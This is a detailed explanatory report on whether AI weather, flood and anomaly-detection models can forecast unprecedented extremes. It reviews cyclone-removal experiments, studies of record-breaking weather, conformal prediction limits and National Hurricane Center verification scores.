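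Training a model on more extreme events doesn't necessarily help it predict extreme events of a different kind. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI weather model's training data. The data still included many storms outside the tropics with very low pressure and violent wind. But low pressure and high wind are much more closely linked in the tropics than elsewhere, and the model failed to forecast the most intense tropical storms.

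### When the response changes the data

As on the Skagit, the response to a forecast can make it look wrong. In an epidemic, people may stay at home, which lowers case counts. Leaving behaviour out of a model can bias its forecasts systematically, according to *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026). But including it is hard at the start of an outbreak, because different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same early case counts and still predict quite different courses for the epidemic.

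*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that in the 1920s the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that comes true after people react to it.

A forecast that correctly accounts for its own effect on people's behavior may still be useless. Suppose people take more care when the forecast is worse, so that a town's chance of an outbreak is 100% minus the chance the health agency announces. If the agency announces 80%, the chance becomes 20%. Only a forecast of 50% would be accurate, so the agency would have to announce 50% for every town. About half the towns would then have outbreaks, and nobody could tell from the forecasts which ones. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative,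 Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that forecasts that influence outcomes can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a model retrained on the results of successful interventions can underestimate the danger to people who don't receive one. In December 2025, for example, dams lowered the Skagit River's crest during an extreme storm. A model trained on records of that storm and crest, without data on the dams, would predict too low a crest if the same storm arrived when the reservoirs were already full.

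One remedy is to forecast the outcome of each possible action separately, for instance one flood crest if the dams hold water back and another if they don't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that this removes the circularity if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Separate forecasts also let an emergency manager compare the actions before choosing one. But past records show only the outcome of the action that was taken, so forecasts for the others have to come from a physical model or from comparable cases.

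### Instruments lost in the disaster

During Hurricane Helene in 2024, the Nolichucky River at Embreeville, Tennessee, rose from about 10 feet to 19 feet in four hours. The gauge stopped sending data at 11:15 a.m., and WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, attributed this to an "equipment malfunction". The U.S. Geological Survey, which monitors the country's rivers, later reported that the gauge and a nearby bridge had been destroyed.

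Hurricane Helene set at least 34 provisional flood records across the south-east, according to USGS, and destroyed or damaged many of the gauges there. After one gauge stopped reporting at 19 feet, software that fills gaps by repeating the last reading would have shown the river holding steady at that level. A safer design would alert someone when a gauge stops reporting during a storm. The missing readings also affect later models. USGS crews surveyed high-water marks to find the peak, but such marks don't show how fast the water rose, so the training record lacks the hours that would have been most useful to a model.

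### What each kind of tool can do with a new crisis

In an unprecedented event, an anomaly detector has an advantage over a forecasting model because it needs examples only of normal conditions, while the forecasting model needs comparable past events. Suppose a landslide blocks a river upstream of a town and the water level at the town's gauge drops sharply. The detector flags the drop, but it would flag a broken sensor in the same way. The forecasting model, trained on data in which levels fall only after rain stops, predicts that the river will keep falling. A hydrologist who wonders where the water has gone may realise that it is collecting behind the debris and could arrive all at once.

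The detector's advantage also shrinks once the crisis is under way. When every reading is abnormal, another flag adds little information, and the manager needs to know what will happen next.

### Can a model recognise unfamiliar conditions?

A model can pass unfamiliar cases to a person only if it can detect that they are unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection methods are meant to provide this ability, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods measure something else.

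Many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs use the model's uncertainty about which label to choose. A camera system trained to tell smoke from fog may be unsure about a familiar hazy morning but confident that an unfamiliar dust storm is smoke. In tests on photographs, thresholds set to pass 95% of familiar images also passed, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation. But that representation contains only the information needed for the model's original task. Training one network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the distance method separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance.

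The obvious repairs have problems of their own:

- **Asking several models.** Disagreement among them can serve as a warning, but it shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, however strange the next event is.
- **Training on odd examples.** This improved detection on most of the tests with new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A flood camera has to cope with rain on its lens as well as report it.
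- **Estimating how common an input is.** By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input *x* is new depend on *p*(*x* | new) / *p*(*x* | familiar). Training data give an estimate of the denominator only.

These experiments used photographs and text, not river gauges, but the last objection applies to any kind of data, and theorists have turned it into formal limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that under several sets of conditions, no algorithm can learn to detect inputs unlike its training data, though some of those conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that learning to do this can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and the amount of data is not capped in advance.

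As a rough illustration, suppose that a river gauge's past readings all lie between 1 and 3 metres. A reading of 3.1 metres could be ordinary high water that had not been recorded before, or the start of something new, and the past readings fit both. The problem becomes solvable if there is a guaranteed gap between the two, for example if new events always differ by more than half a metre from anything ordinary conditions can produce. The detector can then accept every reading within half a metre of a past one and flag the rest. It will never miss a new event, and its false alarms will become rarer as data accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data often have helpful properties of this sort. However, a crisis that develops gradually out of ordinary conditions has no such gap.

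### Calibration and guaranteed intervals

A calibrated model can still be badly wrong about unusual days, because calibration is measured on average and a few extreme days barely affect it. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of flooding on each of 1,000 days, and floods follow on exactly 100 of them. Ten of the 1,000 days might have had record rainfall and all flooded, while only 90 of the other 990 did.

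Conformal prediction turns the forecast of any model, however poor, into an interval with a guaranteed probability of containing the outcome. For example, a forecaster can set an upper limit on tomorrow's river level using 99 past days that the model didn't train on. She records how far the river rose above the forecast on each day, sorts these errors from smallest to largest and finds the 90th, say 0.6 metres. The limit is tomorrow's forecast plus 0.6 metres. If tomorrow is exchangeable with the past days, meaning that shuffling all 100 days would leave the probabilities unchanged, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The river then has a 90% chance of staying within the limit, because it does so whenever tomorrow's error is among the first 90.

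The guarantee assumes that errors are exchangeable, so that a new error is equally likely to take any place when ranked by size among the past ones. A new kind of event violates this assumption. If a levee has failed overnight, for example, tomorrow's error will probably be larger than all the past errors.

The standard method also needs a lot of data to set limits at very high confidence. A 99.9% limit from 99 days would require the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the method returns an infinite limit. It needs at least 999 days. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) instead fits a curve to the largest errors and extends it beyond the data. The researchers calibrated their method on ten years of daily flows in the river Aare at Bern and tested it on the next 38. At 99.99% confidence the standard method gave infinite limits, while theirs gave finite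 ones that the river exceeded no more often than it should. However, they left out all the data after 1999 because of what they call a major distribution shift. Their method therefore handles rare events on a river whose behaviour is stable, but not on one that has changed.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used the COVID-19 disruption to test models on eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting payment terms or shipping conditions. The models trained on data from before February 2020, and Lee used data from the following six months to calibrate conformal prediction sets meant to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. After July 2020, the share of cases in which the set contained the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by more than 70 on three others. Standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, but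 the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the size of the drop. A duty officer with such a detector would know that conditions had changed but not whether the forecast was still usable.

Lee found that a model's dependence on its single most important input was a better guide. This measure wrongly flagged two of the tasks, and it worked much less well for neural networks than for the decision-tree models in the main study. But engineers can check it before an emergency, and there is already reason to be suspicious of a flood model that relies mostly on one gauge.

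Adaptive versions of conformal prediction widen the prediction interval after a miss and narrow it after a success. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports simulations in which the standard method's coverage dropped to about 84% against a target of 90%, while adaptive methods stayed close to the target. Lee found that adaptation also restored coverage after the pandemic shift, but with much less informative predictions. Adaptive methods can correct errors only after some have occurred, and a flash flood, unlike an epidemic with daily counts, usually doesn't allow time for that.

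### How well models can generalise

Despite these failures, models can sometimes handle events unlike those they were trained on. An event that is new to one place may be familiar somewhere else. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for a single ocean basin, the model still forecast them there, though less well than a model trained on all the data. They also cite work that found a similar transfer for extreme rainfall. In hydrology, *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM extrapolated well to the flooding from Hurricane Harvey, given suitable training settings and well-chosen rain gauges. That result covers only one flood, but Baste and colleagues also cite a stress test by Frame and others that withheld extreme American floods from training. On the most extreme events,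 the LSTM beat one conventional model and did only slightly worse than another.

Training on a wider range of data helps, but only up to a point. When Baste and colleagues trained a larger network on Swiss and American rivers together, the highest forecast rose from 60 mm to 110 mm, but the largest flood in the combined data was 299 mm.

Building physics into the model can remove the ceiling. In a hybrid model, a neural network sets the parameters of a conventional model that tracks the amount of water. In Baste and colleagues' test, the hybrid's forecast rose by 51% when rainfall rose by 39%, although the hybrid was slightly less accurate than the LSTM overall. Acuña Espinoza and Loritz (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, also found that hybrids performed much like an LSTM in most cases, but in the most extreme ones they had slightly lower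 errors and predicted higher peaks.

But building a physical constraint into a model doesn't ensure that the rest of its behavior is realistic. One hybrid model that Li and colleagues tested in *HydroTuring* passed the extreme-rain test but failed six others. When they turned its snow into rain without changing the amount of water, its runoff changed by 35% of that amount. Conventional models were about as consistent overall as AI-based ones, passing 76% of the tests that applied to them, compared with 74%. A model's equations can be readable and still be wrong. In forecasts of record-breaking weather, however, the leading physics-based model still outperforms the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

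Simulations can supply examples of disasters that are missing from the records. Sun and colleagues point to rare-event sampling, a group of methods that concentrate computing time on simulations heading towards an extreme event. They report promising results with conventional weather models and suggest adding fast AI models to the process. But a model trained on simulated storms will also learn the simulator's mistakes, and for the worst storms there may be no observations to reveal them.

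### People also judge by precedent

SAPEA concluded that AI is not yet well suited to situations that are new or lack suitable training data. This justifies giving the decision to a person only if the person would do better, and people also have difficulty with unfamiliar situations.

In June 2016, the river Ahr in western Germany had its largest flood since gauge measurements began. Local people regarded it as the flood of the century, and the state environment agency classified it as one. The flood of July 2021 was several times larger. According to *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), an article in the district yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler, the gauge at Altenahr had been recording only since 1947, and the 2021 disaster was a repetition of the flood of 1804.

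Unlike a model trained on the Altenahr record, people can learn from the 1804 flood without a gauge reading, and they can ask what would happen if twice as much rain fell as ever before. But the article suggests that in 2021 most residents were thinking of the 2016 flood, and that they had long accepted an occasional flooded cellar as part of living by the river.

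## Retrospective tests of weather models on record-breaking events

Weather archives allow much larger tests of how models handle unprecedented events than one river's flood records do. In a retrospective test, researchers start a model from the conditions on a date outside its training period and compare the forecast with what happened next. They can repeat this thousands of times, run an AI model and a physics-based one on the same days, or retrain a model with certain storms left out. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

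### Training a model without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a gray swan is an event that is physically possible but stronger and rarer than anything in the training data. The researchers created some artificially in the cyclone experiment mentioned earlier, which used ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and an AI weather model called FourCastNet. A cyclone is stronger the lower the air pressure at its centre, so they used pressure to decide which storms to remove from the training data. They prepared five training sets:

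- the complete data;
- the data without any moment at which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removes roughly the Category 3–5 cyclones;
- a control set of the same size, which lacked a random selection of other moments but kept every strong cyclone;
- two sets that lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

They trained five versions of the model on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

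One of these was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. For each training set, five models were each run from 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts of Lee. With the complete data or the control set, almost all the forecasts reached Category 5 pressure, below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When the training data left out strong cyclones, every forecast began with Lee weakening, and pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. A forecaster with only these runs would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and would have seen no sign of a problem because all 255 forecasts agreed.

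The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in the reduced training set, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the range in the training data. The control models did well, so the cause wasn't a general shortage of data. The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, cyclone paths and Category 1–2 storms, so an agency that chose a model by its average accuracy would not have noticed the errors on stronger storms.

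Removing strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data did less harm. The models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones predicted that all 13 Category 5 storms tested there would intensify, and for 3 of them they did about as well as models trained on the full data. They apparently learned much of what they needed from strong Atlantic cyclones, because storms in the two basins work in the same way.

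Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failure came from bad physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward pull of low pressure in a cyclone roughly balances the outward effects of the wind's rotation and the Earth's:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, *V* the wind speed around it, *g* gravity and *f* a term for the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance. But the models trained on the complete data violated it about as badly, and they still predicted Category 5 storms. Forcing a model to respect the balance might therefore not help it to predict storms stronger than those in its training data.

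Newer models may do better on this kind of check. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, ranked cyclone forecasts by wind and by pressure. The correlations between the two rankings were −0.83 and −0.84 for two recent AI models, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. This is a looser test, since a model can pass it even if all its winds are too weak. Average error is a poor guide to physical realism. For a heat event in April 2025, *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) compared two AI models whose errors differed by only about 4%, and scored one 63 and the other 50 for physical structure.

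The experiment covered one older model and one kind of storm, partly because retraining is expensive. It also excluded from the training data storms that operational models do train on. Its results are most directly a reason for caution when a cyclone is stronger than any in the worldwide data or develops in an unfamiliar way.

### The records of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested existing models, without retraining them, on real record-breaking weather. For each land cell of a global grid and each month of the year, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted values beyond those limits in 2020 as records, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate weather events is far smaller, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of cells and on several days.

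One retrospective test compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over the whole test year, the AI models generally had smaller errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, with the largest gap at short lead times. The result was the same for 2018.

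The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the local maximum in the training data. HRES showed this pattern much less. The AI models also tended to err on the same events, possibly because they had learned the same biases from ERA5. If an emergency manager consults three of them and none predicts a record, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts.

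Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models had a structural problem with extrapolation and that agencies should not yet rely on them alone for warnings. Replies have mostly disputed the conclusion about extrapolation.

### Why a good average forecast misses records

The three AI models each produce one forecast, and their training favours a small squared error. Suppose that on Monday the available information leaves four temperatures equally likely for Thursday: 37, 39, 41 and 43°C. A forecast of *f* has an average squared error of

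[(*f* − 37)² + (*f* − 39)² + (*f* − 41)² + (*f* − 43)²] / 4.

This is smallest when *f* is 40, the average of the four. If the old record is 40°C, the best forecast by this measure doesn't predict a new record, although there is a 50% chance of one. A town whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss they prevent should act on a 50% chance, but a trigger based only on the single forecast would not fire.

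Suppose a researcher examines only the days that broke the record. Those days average 42°C, so the forecast looks 2 degrees too low. On days above 42°C, it looks 3 degrees too low. The forecast appears to get worse the further temperatures exceed the record, even though it has no bias over all days and an ideal forecaster could not improve on it by this measure.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this in general. If μ is the ideal average forecast and *Z* the outcome, the average error on outcomes above a threshold *u* is

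μ − E[*Z* | *Z* > *u*].

This is negative whenever outcomes both above and below *u* are possible, and raising *u* never makes it less negative. So the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are not, by themselves, evidence of a cap.

Judging forecasts only on extreme days also favours exaggeration. In the example, always forecasting 43°C would give an average squared error of 14 over all days, compared with 5 for the forecast of 40°C. On record days alone, the error would be 2 for the 43°C forecast and 5 for the 40°C forecast. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of it and ran two further checks. The first compared HRES with one of the AI models on cases in which both had *forecast* a record. The second counted false alarms as well as misses while varying the threshold for calling a forecast a record. HRES did better on both.

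The averaging effect also can't fully explain why HRES performed better. If a physics-based run forecast one of the four temperatures at random, it would also be 2 degrees too low on average on record days, and its squared error would be 10, twice that of the average forecast. HRES must therefore have tended towards extremes, contained better information about these events, or benefited from the data used to judge it.

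Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tested how much information the muted forecasts contain. They converted each forecast, including those from HRES, into probabilities based on what had followed similar forecasts from the same model. GraphCast then scored better than HRES on monthly records in temperature, air pressure, wind and 24-hour rain, at every lead time from one to ten days. However, they fitted the conversion to the same 2020 data they tested it on, so the scores show what a perfect correction could achieve. When they fitted it to earlier years for Pangu-Weather and HRES, the ranking mostly held for the top 1% of values, but the scores generally fell further short of those from a perfect correction at more extreme thresholds.

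An agency can allow for forecasts that understate extremes by lowering its pre-agreed trigger, as with the flood siren set at 40 mm instead of 80. In a related test on records from 2022, Biegert and colleagues found that the AI models' errors were mostly misses, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms. The same trigger would therefore lead to different mistakes depending on which model the agency used.

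### Scoring an ensemble

An ensemble avoids the averaging problem because it can represent all four temperatures. To compare ensembles fairly, researchers need a score that covers ordinary days as well as extreme ones and gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate.

The Brier score is a simple way to score probability forecasts. For a forecast probability *p*, the score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and lower is better. When the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% averages 0.21, while a forecast of 60% averages 0.30. Forecasting the true probability always gives the best average score, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. Scoring only the days when the event happened removes this property, because the best forecast is then always 100%.

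The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, so it also reflects how far off the forecast was. To concentrate on records without discarding ordinary days, researchers count only thresholds above the old record *u*:

∫ from *u* to ∞ of [*F*(*z*) − **1**(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, *y* is the actual temperature, and **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The scores for the four equally likely temperatures and a record of 40°C are as follows.

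| Forecast | Average score, all days | Average score, record days only |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40°C | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Always 43°C | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble of 37, 39, 41 and 43°C | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The exaggerated forecast seems better than the average one when only record days are counted, but worse when all days are included. The ensemble has the lowest score in both columns.

### AI ensembles on the records of 2022

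In October 2026, two groups applied such scores to newer AI models that produce ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison covered forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead.

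Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. During the July 2022 heatwave, the physics-based forecasts for London converged below the actual temperature as the day approached. Every member was too cool at both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

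These shares count only days on which a record occurred, so an ensemble whose forecasts were too warm all year would do well on them. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble had a share of 9–16%, as good as WeatherNext 2, but it then forecast too many records. Three days ahead, only 72 records occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble.

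The Brier score also penalises false alarms, so it gives stronger evidence. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected physics-based ensemble by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the statistical correction by 14%. The AI ensembles were ahead at every lead time and in every region that Wessel and colleagues examined, though WeatherGen's advantage for records almost disappeared in Australia.

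Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, two to ten days ahead. They also compared results by depth, the margin by which a value breaks the old record, measured in units of the local year-to-year variation in that month's extremes. Two days ahead, the AI models improved on the physics-based ensemble's record-focused CRPS for heat by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at a depth of two units. A hard cap in the AI models would be expected to make the improvement shrink with depth, but it grew.

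But most of that growing lead came from days on which no such extreme occurred. The physics-based ensemble forecast these very deep heat records about eight times as often as they happened, so an AI model could score much better just by giving them less probability. Only 28 cases that deep occurred, some probably in the same heatwave, and on those cases WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Scoring only the cases where an extreme occurred favours whichever model predicts extremes more readily, so this doesn't prove that WeatherNext 2 was worse. Still, the large percentages are mainly evidence of fewer false alarms, and little evidence of whether the model would forecast the next extraordinary heatwave.

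In forecasts of cold two days ahead, the AI models' gains furthest beyond the old record came partly or mostly from the extremes that did occur. The AI models' results were less favourable for wind. Three of the four beat the physics-based ensemble at the old record, but two of those three lost their advantage further beyond it at longer lead times. Ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, both scored about 5% worse than the ensemble. The fourth, a small version of WeatherGen's underlying model, scored worse than the ensemble for wind throughout.

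### The choice of reference data

The two groups appear to disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many very deep ones. The groups used different grids and thresholds. Van Velthoven and colleagues also judged the forecasts mainly against ERA5, whereas Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES forecasts start from.

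ERA5 and the operational analysis both combine observations with a model, and they often differ on extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 were in both, although many of the others were close together in place and time. The operational analysis has finer detail, so it can show a hot valley that ERA5 blends with the surrounding mountains.

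Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how much this can matter by going back to the single forecasts for 2020. They kept the same ERA5 records and the same forecasts, made two days ahead, and changed only the data against which they measured the errors:

| Typical error on records (root mean square) | Measured against ERA5 | Measured against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
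| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

Which model does better on record heat depends on the dataset used as the reference. HRES starts from the operational analysis and this version of GraphCast starts from ERA5, so each has an advantage when tested against its own data. For wind, HRES did better on observed records with either dataset.

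The reference doesn't fully explain the original result, even for heat. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast adjusted to the operational analysis, using data that included 2020 itself, and HRES still beat it on record-breaking events. However, that version also produced a single forecast, so the averaging effect still applied.

Thermometer readings offer a way to settle such disputes. Wessel and colleagues checked the ensembles against 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models again did better. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But 50–52% of those records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Models with grid cells tens of kilometres wide miss some of the local heat that people experience.

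### Local records, cyclones and rain

A weather event can break a local record and still resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for its region. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead, and researchers attribute this to similar events elsewhere in the training data. The one-basin cyclone experiment also supports this explanation. Most of the records of 2020 and 2022 may have had similar precedents elsewhere, so success on them doesn't show that a model could forecast an event with no precedent anywhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere doesn't have to break a record, and a test built on records would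 leave out any that don't.

A difference in training data makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Sun and colleagues removed every comparable storm, and the model failed. The October studies removed nothing and found that AI ensembles did well on local heat records. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation. Nobody has yet repeated the cyclone experiment with one of the new ensembles, which would be the most direct test.

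For cyclones, the newer models are better at predicting where a storm will go than how strong it will be. Chalumeau and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For the 2025 storms, the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cases they could score. However, it tended to underestimate peak winds, and its ensemble had calibration errors. The researchers chose storms already known to have reached hurricane strength, so the test doesn't measure how often the models predict cyclones that never form. An evacuation planner could use the predicted path to decide which stretch of coast to prepare, but would need another source for wind strength.

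Forecasts of extreme rain are harder to judge because the reference data are poor, which is why Zhang and colleagues left it out. Biegert and colleagues based their rain result on daily totals over grid cells more than 100 km wide, but a flash flood can depend on an hour of rain over one valley. Combining AI and physics-based models may help. For the July 2023 floods in North China, according to the same review that covers Dubai, researchers ran a detailed regional physics-based model inside a global forecast. Using Pangu-Weather for the global forecast instead of an American physics-based model extended useful predictions of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5.

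In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to generate rainstorms over south-east Texas, leaving out the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the first rainfall of each withheld storm and a setting that called for an extreme event. Encouragingly, for a typical storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. But a forecaster watching the first hours of rain doesn't know whether to choose the extreme setting. The model can supply storms for testing drains and evacuation plans, but that is a different task from predicting an extreme storm.

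### Using these forecasts in warnings

It is safer to act on an AI forecast of a record than to hold back because there is none. In the 2020 comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, 62% of the wind records that GraphCast forecast two days ahead occurred according to ERA5, and 72% according to the operational analysis. But GraphCast forecast only 22% of the records in ERA5 and 13% of those in the operational analysis. An agency could reasonably let such a forecast start preparations automatically, but the absence of one is a poor reason to overrule a duty officer, since even a unanimous ensemble can be wrong, as happened with Hurricane Lee.

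Ensembles make better triggers than single forecasts because an agency can weigh their probabilities against the consequences of acting and waiting. The agency would still need to check those probabilities against its own stations and for its own hazard, since good results for heat don't carry over to wind or rain. It also shouldn't treat the hottest ensemble member as the worst case, because about half of the records at the weather stations exceeded it. Some of the ensembles that were too cool may still have predicted a record, but a hospital that planned for their highest temperature would have prepared for too little heat.

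None of these tests included the people who turn a forecast into a warning. Wessel and colleagues point out that weather services correct raw forecasts, blend several models and add meteorologists' judgement. A forecaster who knows that a model underestimates how severe extremes will be can adjust for it. If the model triggers a siren directly, somebody has to build in that correction beforehand.

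Zhang and colleagues' advice to run both AI and physics-based models still holds, even though AI ensembles now forecast heat better. Their errors differ, so a disagreement between them is good reason to call a forecaster. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both usually start from the same estimate of current conditions and share any error in it. That estimate generally comes from a physics-based model, as does the reconstructed weather used to train AI models, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). If a weather service let its physics-based model deteriorate to save money, it would lose that comparison and eventually make its AI forecasts worse.

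## Performance in use: forecasts and detections that people act on

Operating records, unlike tests on past weather, reflect how people read a forecast and decide whether to issue a warning. The fullest records cover hurricanes, because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks its Atlantic and eastern Pacific forecasts against what each storm did.

### How the Hurricane Center scores forecasts

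While a storm is active, an NHC forecaster issues an official forecast every six hours. It gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed for set times between 12 hours and five days ahead. The forecaster consults many computer models, which in 2025 included AI models in live operation for the first time.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scored the official forecasts and the models for that season, using only the versions that forecasters had in time. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and intensity error is the difference in wind speed. Skill compares either error with that of a simple statistical baseline, which extrapolates from the storm's recent behaviour and from past storms:

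skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

A forecast with zero skill is no better than the baseline. The average errors in the Atlantic were as follows, with track errors in nautical miles (1.15 miles each) and wind errors in knots (1.15 mph each).

| Forecast | Track, 2 days | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 2 days | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
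| Official (human) | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| European physics-based model | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| American physics-based model (GFS) | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| Statistical baseline | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

The track errors of DeepMind's model, which Google calls WeatherNext, were 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's at one to three days ahead. At four and five days, the two were almost equally accurate. In the eastern Pacific, the model's advantage appeared at longer lead times and was larger, reaching 27% at four days, but the official forecast was better on wind speed at every lead time.

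Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the company's model can give an extra day of warning. One comparison from the Atlantic supports this, since the model's three-day track error was about the same as the European physics-based model's two-day error. Against the official forecast, the gain at that range was closer to nine hours, and at five days the model had no advantage over either.

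### Official forecast or AI model?

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett urged people to focus on the official forecast because analysis of many storms showed it to be more skilful and consistent than any individual model. But *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, reported that DeepMind outperformed the official forecast at nearly every lead time.

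The Hurricane Center's figures for Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 support Local 10's verdict. Local 10 overrated the model's intensity forecasts, which had the smaller error at only three of eight lead times. Hogsett's statement fits the longer record better. Over 2023–25, the official forecast was about as good as the best blends of models and better than any individual model in the Atlantic, but that comparison didn't include DeepMind's model, which arrived in 2025.

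Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026) also somewhat overstates the model's performance. It cites the verification report as finding WeatherNext the top individual model for both track and intensity, but in the eastern Pacific, physics-based models built specifically for hurricanes beat it on intensity in forecasts 60 hours or more ahead.

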